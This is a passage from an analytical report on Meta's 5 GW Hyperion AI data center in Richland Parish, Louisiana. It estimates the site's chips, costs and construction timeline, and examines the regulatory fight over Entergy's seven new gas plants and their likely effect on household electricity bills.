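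By October 27, Meta's shares had fallen almost 19 percent from their September high, erasing the year's gains, according to *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year* (2026) from The Bull, an Australian investment site. The article linked the fall to doubts that Meta's AI spending would pay off soon enough. Meta then priced its ordinary shares at $625, nearly 20 percent below the high, so it had to offer 40 million shares to raise $25 billion, instead of the 32 million it would have needed at the September high.

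AI shares in general fell that autumn, so the drop didn't simply reflect investors' views of Meta, let alone of one data center. The New Mexico penalty and the share sale itself gave investors other reasons to sell. At $625 a share, Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion, so selling the full $95 billion of stock would give new investors around 6 percent of the company.

In *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, Almazora (2026) took the sale as a sign that even the technology companies with the most cash were under pressure. The cash flow figures support that, but they don't show that Meta was short of money for Louisiana in particular. Meta could still sell $25 billion of shares after a steep fall in their price. A longer slump would matter more, because Meta would have to sell a larger part of the company to fund each building or borrow more.

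### What Meta wants the computers for

The state calls Hyperion Meta's largest AI training cluster, and Meta's Rachel Peterson called the project "a cornerstone of our global infrastructure". Zuckerberg has linked Hyperion to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the company's most advanced models. Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than people.

Zuckerberg gave investors a more commercial account on July 29. He said AI was already helping Meta's main business, advertising, and was "opening the door to entirely new enterprise opportunities". Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue that quarter, so for now it has to pay for the campus. Sales of AI to other companies would have to grow enormously to pay for a project of this size.

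In October, Meta (2026) announced Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg called it Meta's "first frontier model", meaning one of the most capable available, and a step toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Deutscher reported that the most advanced version beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on several popular tests, including one of difficult programming tasks. Meta now has a competitive model to improve and sell, which gives it a better case for more computing than it had in July.

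Meta also reported that its Muse models had reduced the cost of processing content in internal tests, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Cheaper processing could let Meta use fewer computers, but it could also make new uses affordable. If each task took half as much computing but people requested three times as many tasks, Meta would need 50 percent more computing.

Meta's spending suggests that it expected to need more. It raised the bottom of its spending forecast in October and also said it would move investment from its virtual reality business to AI. On December 1, *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026) still described the campus as a $50 billion project.

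## What five gigawatts would hold and how the site compares with others

Meta's plans for more AI computing depend on a campus that had no computers running in late 2026. Meta has published the site's floor area and power figures but few engineering details, so outsiders must infer the rest from utility filings, satellite images and what Meta has said about its other sites.

### Buildings, power and cooling

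The first plan had up to nine buildings, according to Jain's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Nine buildings would average about 440,000 square feet each, and about 230 MW each based on the 2.064 GW in S&P's rating report. The July 2026 plan has about 2.5 times the floor area and 2.4 times the power, so Meta probably intends the new buildings to use about as much power per square foot as the first ones. At the same average size, the full campus would have more than 20 buildings.

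High-voltage lines bring power to substations, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables then carry the power to the buildings. Equipment inside lowers the voltage again and feeds the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Batteries typically supply power for the first moments of an outage, and diesel generators take over if it lasts longer.

A single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 144 kilowatts, as much as 115 average American homes. At SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, 110,000 of these chips and their servers use 220 megawatts, according to a company filing cited in *Colossus 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip, and each rack holds 72 chips.

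Air alone can't easily remove that much heat from one cabinet, so the campus's closed-loop liquid system will carry it to cooling equipment outside the buildings.

People can also estimate a data center's size from above by looking at its outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the fans and calculate how much heat the units can remove. That capacity shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Where another estimate was available, the method's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it.

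Epoch AI usually assumes that total peak demand at sites run by large technology companies is 20 percent higher than the computers' demand. The earlier 6 GW estimate for the campus used the same allowance, though air cooling tends to need more. Epoch AI also finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At those rates the campus would average 3.6 to 4.8 GW, so the 5 GW average used earlier to estimate its emissions is probably a little high.

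### Joining the buildings into one cluster

To make room for a single cluster of 129,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta emptied five neighboring data centers, dug new trenches for fiber and used custom robots to move racks, Converge Digest reports. The full Richland Parish campus would hold many times that number of chips.

In February, Meta (2026) described how it connects buildings at Prometheus, its large AI cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Switches link the chips within each building, and another layer of switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, links the buildings. Meta's example has five buildings. The same layer can join clusters in different regions, at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions (a petabit is a million gigabits).

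Meta says the chips in one part of the network can typically send about 4.5 times as much traffic as the links to the aggregation layer can carry. If each chip had an 800-gigabit-per-second connection and all of them sent data to other buildings at once, each would get only about 180 gigabits per second. Engineers therefore have to divide a training job so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together.

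Distance is a smaller problem, but it affects the equipment. The original Richland Parish site is nearly five miles long, and light takes about 40 microseconds to travel that far through fiber. If a switch at the far end becomes overloaded and signals the sender to pause, data keeps arriving while the signal travels back and the data already in the fiber comes through. On one 800-gigabit link, that could be about 8 megabytes, which the switch has to store or drop. Meta uses switches with more memory on long links for this reason.

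Meta's post is about Prometheus, and Hyperion's network may differ. Meta also doesn't have to use the whole campus for one training run. Deutscher expects the campus to hold some of Meta's own chips alongside Nvidia's, and Meta designed its latest chips mainly for running trained models.

### How many chips would fit

The estimated number of chips is 5 GW divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers, network and other computing equipment. Power for cooling is separate. The table uses three Nvidia systems.

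The first estimate comes from OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where a 103 MW building holds about 50,000 GB200 chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The second comes from Colossus 2, where Epoch AI adds 14 percent to the 220 MW figure to cover equipment outside the servers, which gives 251 MW for 110,000 chips. The third is for Vera Rubin, the next generation of chips. The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that 1 GW would power about 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 256,000 chips.

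| Nvidia system | Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | Chips in 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.1 kilowatts | 2.4 million |
| GB300 | 2.3 kilowatts | 2.2 million |
| Vera Rubin | 3.9 kilowatts | 1.3 million |

The campus would therefore hold roughly 1.3 million to 2.4 million chips. The lower end is more likely because Meta will install most of them in 2028 or later, when it will probably buy Vera Rubin or newer chips. Chips that use even more power than Vera Rubin would lower the total further.

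Hyperion could do more computing with fewer chips. Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. Colossus 2 had about 1,175 of these per megawatt in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects about 2,540 per megawatt for Hyperion's first phase, more than twice as many. At that rate, 5 GW would provide 12.7 million H100 equivalents, nearly 100 times as many as the cluster that Meta emptied five data centers to build.

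These estimates also assume that the computers get the full 5 GW, which they may not. For the first phase, Epoch AI projects 1.632 GW of IT power, while S&P's figure is 2.064 GW. If Meta's 5 GW is overstated in the same proportion, the computers would get just under 4 GW, and the range would fall to about 1.0 million to 1.9 million chips.

### What $50 billion can buy

Meta's $50 billion works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, far too little to pay for both the buildings and the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and network equipment and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. At that price, $50 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW. Even if Meta spent all of it on servers and network equipment, it could buy enough for less than 2 GW.

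Other published estimates are in a similar range or higher. The research firm Bernstein put the cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had given $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein attributed about $3.4 million of the $5.9 million cost of each GB200 rack to computing hardware and the rest to physical infrastructure. Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin is up to $47 billion per gigawatt.

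| Source of the figure | Chips included? | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's July 2026 announcement | Apparently not | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Epoch AI, construction only | No | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| Meta and Blue Owl's first phase | No | $13 billion | $65 billion |
| Bernstein | Yes | $35 billion | $175 billion |
| Epoch AI, everything | Yes | $38 billion | $190 billion |
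| Foxconn | Yes | $47 billion | $235 billion |
| Nvidia | Yes | $50–60 billion | $250–300 billion |

The comparison is approximate because some estimates give the cost per gigawatt of computer power and others per gigawatt of total site power. Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The first phase would cost $16.5 billion per gigawatt instead of $13 billion if its computers get only the 1,632 MW that Epoch AI projects.

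On any of these measures, $10 billion per gigawatt is plausible, if a little low, for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) calls it the "baseline infrastructure budget". The $50 billion probably covers the same kinds of buildings and infrastructure as the earlier $27 billion. It doesn't include Entergy's gas plants, which Meta pays for through its power bills.

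Bloomberg reported that chips and certain related items would raise the total to $250 billion, according to Deutscher. That leaves $200 billion for the equipment, or $40 billion per gigawatt, which is much higher than Epoch AI's $26 billion or the roughly $32 billion that Foxconn's racks would cost. The related items and rising chip prices may account for some of the difference. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* put the total above $200 billion and called the campus the most expensive private infrastructure project in American history. A total of $190 billion to $250 billion is reasonable for a full campus, but Meta hasn't committed to spending that much in Louisiana.

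The larger total raises the likely cost of the sales tax exemption. Fortune's estimate of $3.3 billion in forgone tax was based on $35 billion of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 5 GW would need about $130 billion of servers and network equipment. At the same tax rate, exempting that equipment would forgo $12.4 billion in tax, not counting replacements.

Meta will need to replace the computing equipment regularly. In a model of a typical 1 GW data center, Epoch AI spreads the cost of the equipment and buildings over their useful lives and adds running costs, for a total of about $8.5 billion a year. Five such data centers would cost $42.5 billion a year, about a third of the cash that Meta's operations were bringing in at their 2026 pace. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would rise to $65 billion.

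Electricity makes up only 7 percent of the total cost under the model's assumptions, or about $600 million a year per gigawatt. Foxconn's estimate is $1.3 billion, still much less than the cost of the chips. A company with tens of billions of dollars of chips that can't run without power loses more from a delay than from a high electricity price, which helps explain why Meta was willing to pay for so many new gas plants.

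### Construction by late 2026

Contractors began clearing land in December 2024 and were working on the foundations of the main buildings by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline. By April 19, 2026, Buildings 1 and 2 had complete roofs and much of their cooling equipment, while Buildings 3 and 6 were less advanced. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution images are from April, so progress by December is less certain.

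In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI expected new power stations for a 1.8 GW load to be in service by December 1. It relied on the regional grid operator's plan for substations, which connect the campus to the grid but don't generate power. The date fits Entergy's first contract with Meta, whose 15-year term ends on November 30, 2041, which implies a start on December 1, 2026.

Based on a Meta blog post, Epoch AI expects the first phase to be running in January 2028. It assumes Entergy's first three gas plants will be completed at the same time, but Entergy plans to open two in December 2028 and the third a year later. If the campus started in January 2028, it would have to use power from elsewhere on the grid for most of its first year.

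Epoch AI also shows all 1,632 MW starting on the same day, which is almost certainly a simplification, since other large data centers have opened one or two buildings at a time. Meta's target is 2 GW by 2030, so it will more likely open the first buildings around 2028 and the rest over the next two years.

Meta could open a Hyperion building sooner. In Abilene, Building 4 had a roof by September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it was running eight months later. At that pace, the first two Hyperion buildings would be ready around the start of 2027. But they are probably about twice as large, and Meta has not given that date itself.

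Hyperion isn't being built unusually fast. Large AI sites have taken a median of two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Hyperion would take about three years to start running, though it would pass 1 GW soon afterward.

There is much less evidence of the second phase. Epoch AI wrote in September that there was "no concrete evidence" yet of 5 GW at Holly Ridge alone. That is a strict standard, since Meta has bought the extra land, Fortune (2026) reported work under way there, and Entergy has applied to build seven plants to supply it. These steps are good evidence that Meta intends to build the second phase, but they don't show that it has built much of it.

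### How it compares with other sites

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, except for the full campus figure, which is Meta's own. The sources are Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *Huawei Horinger*, and its pages on the other sites. The running totals are the latest available, dated July 2026 for Shackelford and Milam.

| Site | Running | Planned total | Expected |
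|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion, first phase | 0 MW | 1,632 MW | January 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, full campus | 0 MW | 5,000 MW | No official date |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 1,022 MW | July 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 |
| OpenAI Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | Complete |
| OpenAI Shackelford, Texas | 0 MW | 1,400 MW | November 2028 |
| OpenAI Milam, Texas | 0 MW | 857 MW | December 2028 |
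| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 351 MW | February 2028 |

Companies often advertise larger numbers for the same sites. Epoch AI, for instance, lists Abilene at 1.2 GW when it counts all the power the site uses. Comparing that figure with Hyperion's 5 GW of IT capacity would overstate Abilene's relative size by about 45 percent.

Meta's Prometheus site combines ordinary data centers, rented space and weatherproof tents. Meta used tents to open sooner, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Gas plants beside the tents supply much of their power. Even after Meta finishes everything Epoch AI tracks at Prometheus, the site will have less than two thirds of the power of Hyperion's first phase.

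The gap with China is much wider. Horinger, one of the largest known AI data centers in the country, runs on about a tenth of the power planned for Hyperion's first phase. Even after its expansion, it would have less than a quarter of that power.

### Is it one of the largest ever built?

In July, Louisiana Economic Development said the campus would be the largest in Meta's fleet, which the table supports even if Meta builds only the first phase. It also called the campus "one of the largest data centers ever built". That can't be true while nothing at the site is running, but the claim is much stronger as a prediction.

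Hyperion ranked fourth among planned sites in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It was behind Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin (2,263 MW), the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses (1,925 MW), and OpenAI's site in New Mexico (1,750 MW). Epoch AI says about a fifth of its power estimates could be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the exact order is uncertain.

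That ranking counts only Hyperion's first phase. The full 5 GW would be more than twice the size of Fairwater and larger than OpenAI's three Texas sites combined. It would equal nearly a third of the 15.7 GW at all 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers. But this compares Meta's long-term ambition with projects that other companies are already building and may also expand.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 was the largest in late November 2026, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. If the trend continued, the largest would have more than 5 million by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Hyperion to open with 4.1 million.

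If the same trend continues, another site would by about autumn 2028 reach 12.7 million H100 equivalents, the estimate for the full campus. Shortages of power and money could easily slow that growth, and Meta would probably fill its later buildings with better chips. Hyperion is therefore very likely to be among the world's largest data centers when its first phase is fully running. Whether it ever becomes the largest depends on how soon Meta can build and power the second phase.

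## April to December 2026: the dispute over approving the seven plants

Entergy applied for the seven plants under a fast-track rule that the Commission had adopted three months earlier. Opponents have fought both the plants and the rule.

### What the Lightning directive changed

Under the Commission's 2024 bidding order, a utility that wants to build its own plant must first consider offers from other companies, including offers of renewables and batteries. It must also hire an independent monitor to check how it runs the competition.

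On December 17, 2025, at a meeting in Natchitoches, Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan proposed waiving that order for plants that serve large new customers. He was following Governor Landry's Lightning Speed Initiative, a September 2025 executive order to speed up state approvals for major employers. The Commission adopted Coussan's directive four to one over Davante Lewis's objections, according to Tomich's *Louisiana adopts 'lightning speed' process to power data centers* (2025).

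The table compares the five conditions in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from December 17, 2025 Open Session* (2025) with Entergy's application.

| What the utility must show | Entergy's application for Meta |
|---|---|
| A signed contract with a new or growing customer that wants its first power within five years | Service starts in 2028 |
| A shortage of energy or capacity on the customer's requested dates if the utility doesn't build | Opponents dispute this for most of the plants |
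| A letter from the head of Louisiana Economic Development confirming the customer's interest and its need for power | The agency recruited Meta and promotes the project |
| A contract of at least 15 years, with an option to renew | 20 years, with an option to renew |
| Fixed payments that cover at least half of the plants' fixed costs during the contract | A minimum bill that Entergy set to cover all non-fuel costs |

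The directive also sets staff a target of holding a vote within eight months of an application. The Commission can still reject a plant or disallow imprudent spending. In May 2026, the Commission's side stressed in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Undocketed Technical Conference* (2026) that utilities still had to explain how they would serve a large customer and win approval for the plants. Coussan said "speed does not replace scrutiny", according to the Minden Press-Herald's *Louisiana Public Service Commission adopts lightning amendment to accelerate job growth*.

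Eight months isn't much faster than before, since the Commission approved Meta's first three plants less than ten months after Entergy applied. It exempted those plants from bidding too. Coussan told News From The States that the directive would make that quick approval easier to repeat. The main change is that a utility that meets the five conditions no longer has to argue for a special exemption.

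The last condition is the weakest. In February, Arbaje (2026) warned in *Louisiana’s New Policy Allows Even More Data Center Costs to be Passed* that other ratepayers could end up paying more than half the cost of powering a data center. This is true of the minimum terms. The $3 billion plant in the earlier example costs ratepayers about $6.5 billion over 30 years, including about $4.1 billion in the first 15. A customer could qualify by paying half of that $4.1 billion, leaving everyone else to pay more than two thirds of the $6.5 billion. Meta's contract is much better for ratepayers than the minimum, but the next company's might not be.

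At the same meeting, Lewis proposed that staff write general rules for very large customers, covering minimum bills, cost caps and other protections. The other four commissioners put his proposal off until January. The Commission thus created the fast track before deciding what protections every large customer should have to offer. It later began work on such rules but hadn't finished by August 2026.

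### April to July: a shorter review

Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, called Entergy's application "an unprecedented ask" in the group's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026). On April 15, the commissioners voted four to one to let the case go ahead without a formal recommendation from an administrative law judge, according to Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1 to Fast-Track 5,200 MW of New Gas Plants* (2026), a newsletter summary of reporting by the Monroe News-Star. The new plants equal about half of Entergy's generation in the state, but the newsletter's headline describes them as 43 percent larger than all of it. The vote count is more believable because it matches the Commission's split on both the first three plants and the directive.

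The commissioners had also voted on the first three plants without the judge's recommendation, but only after a hearing. This time they gave up the judge's independent check within a month of the application. In April a critic complained to BIZ Magazine about "hundreds of pages of redacted information".

In June, Landry proposed a framework for protecting ratepayers. But the state constitution makes the Commission independent of the governor, so any protection that Entergy's customers can enforce has to come from the Commission's orders or Meta's contract.

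On July 31, the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists filed testimony from their expert, Burgess. He thought Richland 1 might be urgent but the other six plants weren't, so the full application didn't meet the directive's second condition. He proposed three separate decisions: Richland 1 and 2 in January 2027, Richland 3 and 4 that July, and the Pointe Coupee plants in January 2029. Entergy would have to seek bids for any plant the Commission didn't approve in the current case.

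Entergy replied that approving the plants in stages would be inefficient, overburden everyone involved and "needlessly delay resolution of this matter". That is a weak argument when $16 billion of spending is at stake. But under Burgess's plan, the Pointe Coupee plants would open after January 2033, at least 16 months after Meta's demand is due to reach its full level, and Entergy would need to replace their 2,262 MW in the meantime. Burgess suggested efficiency programs, paying customers to cut their use at busy times, renewing purchase contracts, keeping older plants open and adding solar and batteries. These could cover part of the gap, but 2,262 MW is about half of what the second site seems to need.

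Burgess's concern about the construction schedule is easier to accept. Entergy plans to open six large plants within ten months and a seventh half a year later, while finishing the first three and seeking approval for two others. He couldn't recall any utility building so many so quickly. Entergy has ordered turbines from Mitsubishi and says its construction contract fixes their price, but it still has to find enough skilled workers for all the sites at once.

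### August: the motions and the subpoenas

On August 11, Hawkins reported in *Tracked changes* (2026) that Larry Hand, Entergy's main advocate before the vote on the first three plants, had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. The motions supported Entergy's plans to serve Meta and the carmaker Hyundai.

Lawyers often give judges draft orders, but the other side can normally read them and object. Opponents couldn't do that if Hand sent his changes privately. The report doesn't establish that he changed anyone's vote, since a commissioner who already supported a project might have wanted help with technical wording. Still, the Commission is supposed to decide whether Entergy's proposals are good for the public, and it's a serious problem if Entergy privately helps write those decisions.

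The next day the Commission took up the application again (Louisiana Public Service Commission, *LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2026). The commissioners voted three to one to reject a judge's recommendation to let the parties subpoena Meta's information on jobs and power demand. A photograph published by McEwen shows Lewis, Coussan, Eric Skrmetta and Mike Francis at the session, so the fifth commissioner, Foster Campbell, probably didn't vote.

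The power data matter because Entergy's savings forecast depends on a single demand projection, which Meta supplied and Entergy didn't update during the case. Entergy said it remained confident in the projection and had no better information from Meta. Burgess pointed out that Meta's plans were changing. In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a cloud business to sell AI computing power, so demand at the second site may depend partly on whether that business succeeds.

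Meta has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information from competitors. But the Commission could have used the agreements that parties in these cases already sign, which let them see confidential evidence without publishing it.

Susan Miller of Earthjustice, who represents the two groups, told the Louisiana Radio Network that the compressed timetable limited the parties' ability to analyze evidence and evaluate long-term effects. Burgess, for example, said he hadn't tried to reproduce Entergy's full analysis, partly because some of its spreadsheets contained fixed numbers instead of the underlying calculations.

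### The lawsuit over the directive

On August 18, William Most, a lawyer for the Alliance, asked the Commission to withdraw the Lightning directive. In *Constitutionality of the PSC’s Lightning Directive* (Most, 2026), he argued that the Commission had never given the public proper notice of it. The agenda for the December meeting listed the directive only as "Directive on Commission's Lightning Initiative", and the Commission had no initiative by that name at the time. Coussan's text had circulated among commissioners and staff, but the public didn't see it until minutes before the vote.

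Most relied on a 1977 decision of the Louisiana Supreme Court, which held that a rule change is invalid unless the Commission gives notice of the proposal and a reasonable opportunity for people to comment. In 1983, the court found that publishing a proposed rule in the Commission's official bulletin before a meeting was enough. Most said the bulletin hadn't mentioned the directive.

A few well-connected groups heard about Coussan's draft proposal before the vote, but that isn't the same as public notice. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Large Load & Lightning Directives* (2025) described the proposal two days before the vote, and Burke spoke at the meeting. But the Pelican Institute, which sympathized with the aim of faster approvals, said in a letter to commissioners, *Lightning Initiative* (2025), that the proposal was "being discussed privately".

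The Commission could argue that the directive isn't a rule. According to Most, the Commission's lawyer told Burke in January that there would be no written order because it was "a directive" and not an amendment. But Most's argument on notice looks strong, because the text Coussan read out describes the directive as an "Amendment to the General Order", and the same lawyer said at the meeting that it would apply "in perpetuity" unless the Commission voted to undo it.

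Landowners and community advocates sued the Commission in November, according to WBRZ's *Lawsuit challenges Landry-backed 'lightning' speed approval for data center power projects* (2026). Some of them also have land at stake. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*, reported that landowners said Entergy was threatening to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. In the same application, Entergy asks the Commission to find that its 150-mile line is in the public interest and to exempt the lines Meta is funding, including the 90-mile line to Arkansas, from the Commission's siting rules.

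Hawkins reported that by December 2, groups had asked a judge to stop the vote on the plants. In early December, the Commission was still due to vote on December 16, three weeks after the directive's eight-month target.

A victory in court might only delay the plants, because Entergy also asked the Commission for an ordinary exemption from bidding in case the directive didn't apply. It got such an exemption for the first three plants. But a delay could make the first two of the seven plants late, because Entergy's 40-month construction time, counted from December 16, ends in April 2030, about when they are due to open.

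### What has happened to the cost of the first plants

Entergy's May 2026 monitoring report put the cost of the first three plants and their transmission at $4.42 billion, $465 million more than the original estimate. Who pays the extra depends on how much of it was for plants and how much for power lines, which the total doesn't show. Meta's minimum bill rises to cover higher plant costs while its contract lasts. If the whole increase was for plants, about $270 million of it would still be unpaid when the contract is due to end in 2041, and other customers could have to pay it. Any cost increase on the power line from Mount Olive to Sarepta is charged to all customers from the start.

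The second contract has more protection. Entergy says the construction contract has a fixed price, and a final adjustment in about 2035 would raise Meta's minimum bill to reflect the plants' actual cost. Burgess objects that other customers might have to cover an overrun until then, and that Meta could leave before the adjustment. Entergy also wants to recover the plants' costs outside the caps that normally limit its yearly rate changes.

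The minimum bill does not guarantee all the savings that Entergy expects for other customers. Meta pays the larger of its regular bill and the minimum bill, and Entergy's forecast assumes that the regular bill will be larger. The excess accounts for some of those savings.

In a hypothetical example, the plants cost $1.80 billion a year and Meta's regular bill is $1.90 billion, so other customers gain $100 million. If an overrun raises the yearly cost to $1.88 billion, the minimum bill rises to match, but Meta still pays $1.90 billion and the gain falls to $20 million. The minimum bill therefore protects other customers from a loss during the contract much better than it protects the savings Entergy has advertised.

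Burgess tested how far the project's fixed costs would have to rise to eliminate those savings. The figure is confidential, but he said it was within the normal error of Entergy's estimates. The test fairly measures how easily the savings could disappear, but it exaggerates how much customers could lose beyond that point, because Meta's minimum bill would then start to cover the plants' higher cost.

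### The Texas plant

Besides the new plants, Entergy planned to buy Cottonwood, an existing gas plant in Texas, for $1.8 billion. A consultant estimated that the purchase could add $8 or more to the average Entergy Louisiana customer's monthly bill, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Axios presented this as a test of Entergy's promise that its deal with Meta wouldn't affect other ratepayers.

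The size of the estimate is plausible. If Entergy recovers the $1.8 billion over 20 years, at the same hypothetical 5 percent interest and 10 percent return to shareholders used earlier, the cost in the first full year would be $225 million. If 950,000 of Entergy's 1.1 million customers are households, and households pay 45 percent of shared costs, each household would pay about $9 a month. The calculation leaves out fuel and staff costs, which would raise the figure, and any savings from buying less power elsewhere, which would lower it.

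It is harder to say how much of this cost Meta causes. Entergy will need extra power for Meta between 2028 and 2030, before the first of the seven plants opens. But it also has old plants to retire and expiring purchase contracts, which would leave it short of power even without Meta. Cottonwood isn't in the Meta application, so its cost isn't part of the $2 billion savings forecast. If Entergy bought Cottonwood mainly because of Meta and charged all its customers for it, the forecast would leave out a large cost of serving Meta.

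Entergy may not complete its purchase of the Cottonwood plant. "We know that Cottonwood isn't the shiniest new plant out there," its chief executive, Drew Marsh, told analysts in July. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that Entergy was looking for ways to reduce the effect on customers and that one analyst called the deal "increasingly in doubt". There is no later report that Entergy has completed or abandoned the purchase.

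### Why the two sides reach different answers

On November 30, IEEFA published a report by Catherine Kunkel. She argued that the ten plants would raise customers' bills through higher gas prices, new pipelines and power lines, and stranded costs if demand for AI is lower than expected. *Report warns Meta's power build-out could drive up Entergy customers' bills* (White, 2026) covered the findings in the Baton Rouge Business Report. IEEFA said these issues show that "data centers are not paying their own way".

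That overstates the problem with the second contract, since Meta would pay most of the plants' cost for 20 years. IEEFA's announcement of the report also doesn't estimate how much bills would rise. IEEFA argues that the contract leaves risks with other customers, while Entergy's $2 billion is a forecast that depends on the company's assumptions. The two differ mainly because of five assumptions.

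One question is how much power Meta will use. Entergy's forecast assumes the campus will run close to its maximum demand almost all the time, a rate Burgess calls very high for any customer. Epoch AI's finding that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity suggests he may be right. If Meta's peak demand and its average use as a share of that peak were both 10 percent lower than expected, it would use 19 percent less electricity. Its regular bill would fall toward the minimum, and most of the savings could disappear.

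The dispute also covers fuel. Entergy's analysis used a single forecast of gas prices. At 80 percent of full output, the ten plants would burn roughly 0.9 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a little under 1 percent of US production. That alone is unlikely to change the national price much, so Kunkel's warning about permanently higher gas prices depends on many other companies building gas plants too. Her point about pipelines is stronger, because Entergy would spread the cost of new pipeline capacity across all its customers, and Burgess says the price Entergy assumed is only an estimate.

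The two sides also disagree about what happens if Meta leaves. Entergy's $2 billion figure assumes that Meta renews in 2048 and finishes paying for the plants. Burgess wants the Commission to limit other customers' share of the unpaid balance to $2 billion if Meta doesn't renew. He calls this an equal split, which implies that about $4 billion would remain unpaid. That is more than the $3.4 billion for the gas plants alone, probably because it includes other equipment such as the 150-mile power line.

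If Meta left earlier, other customers could have to pay more. Meta would owe a termination fee intended to cover Entergy's unrecovered costs, but Burgess says the fee wouldn't apply to plants that Entergy chose to keep, called retained generators. Entergy could then ask other customers to pay for them. Entergy says these plants would be useful even without Meta. That may be true of some, but keeping plants also lets shareholders continue earning a return, and Entergy hasn't said how it would decide which ones customers need. Burgess proposes barring Entergy from charging customers in general for a retained plant before 2048, though Entergy could look for another large company to pay.

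Entergy also requires financial security from Meta, including a guarantee from the parent company and insurance against default. The insurance would initially last only three to five years, and insurers wouldn't sell enough to cover Entergy's full exposure. Burgess wants Meta to put up other collateral worth at least half of the unpaid cost of the plants.

The fourth assumption concerns shared power lines. The new 150-mile line will last much longer than Meta's 20 years of minimum bills, and its price is still a very early estimate. Burgess accepts that new transmission may be worth having for its own sake. If so, it is reasonable for other customers to pay part of the cost, but Entergy analyzed all the plants, batteries and lines as one package, so its results don't show which parts would benefit those customers.

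The last assumption concerns power before the new plants open. Entergy's forecast includes a cost for the expected shortage, based on the cost of building a simpler type of gas plant. The savings would shrink if Entergy had to pay more than that for temporary supplies, or if it bought a plant like Cottonwood and charged all its customers for it. Entergy may also have trouble at first moving power north from the Pointe Coupee plants, because the 150-mile line isn't due until December 2031, up to a year after the first of them.

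### One household's bill

Entergy hasn't estimated how the seven plants would affect an average household's bill. This example assumes that a household uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month in the early 2030s and that, as in the Cottonwood calculation, 950,000 households share 45 percent of costs and savings. Each $100 million a year that Entergy's other customers save or lose would then change the household's bill by about $4 a month.

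For the first three plants, the table uses Larry Hand's 2025 estimate of "plus or minus $1 or so" a month, which BIZ Magazine reported. New Louisiana, which supports the project, gave a similar range of $0.89 to $1.56 for yearly fluctuations by 2030.

| Effect on the monthly bill | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Second agreement, apart from extra fuel costs | –$3.90: Entergy's $1.968 billion saving, spread over 20 years | $0: Meta pays only its minimum bill |
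| First three plants | –$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Fuel and pipelines | $0: costs match Entergy's forecast | +$2.40: average fuel cost is $2 per megawatt-hour higher |
| Cottonwood | $0: Entergy drops the purchase | +$8.00: the consultant's estimate |
| Total | –$4.90 | +$11.40 |

Cottonwood accounts for about half of the difference between the two cases. Without it, bills rise by $3.40 a month in the unfavorable case. The fuel figure is invented, and changes in gas prices unrelated to Meta could easily move bills by more than that.

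The larger risk comes later. If Meta left in 2048 with $4 billion unpaid, and Entergy recovered all of it over 15 years at the same hypothetical rates, a household would pay about $22 a month in the first year, in 2048 dollars. Burgess's cap would cut that to about $11. If Entergy needed the plants by then, it could avoid building others, so households would get something for the money.
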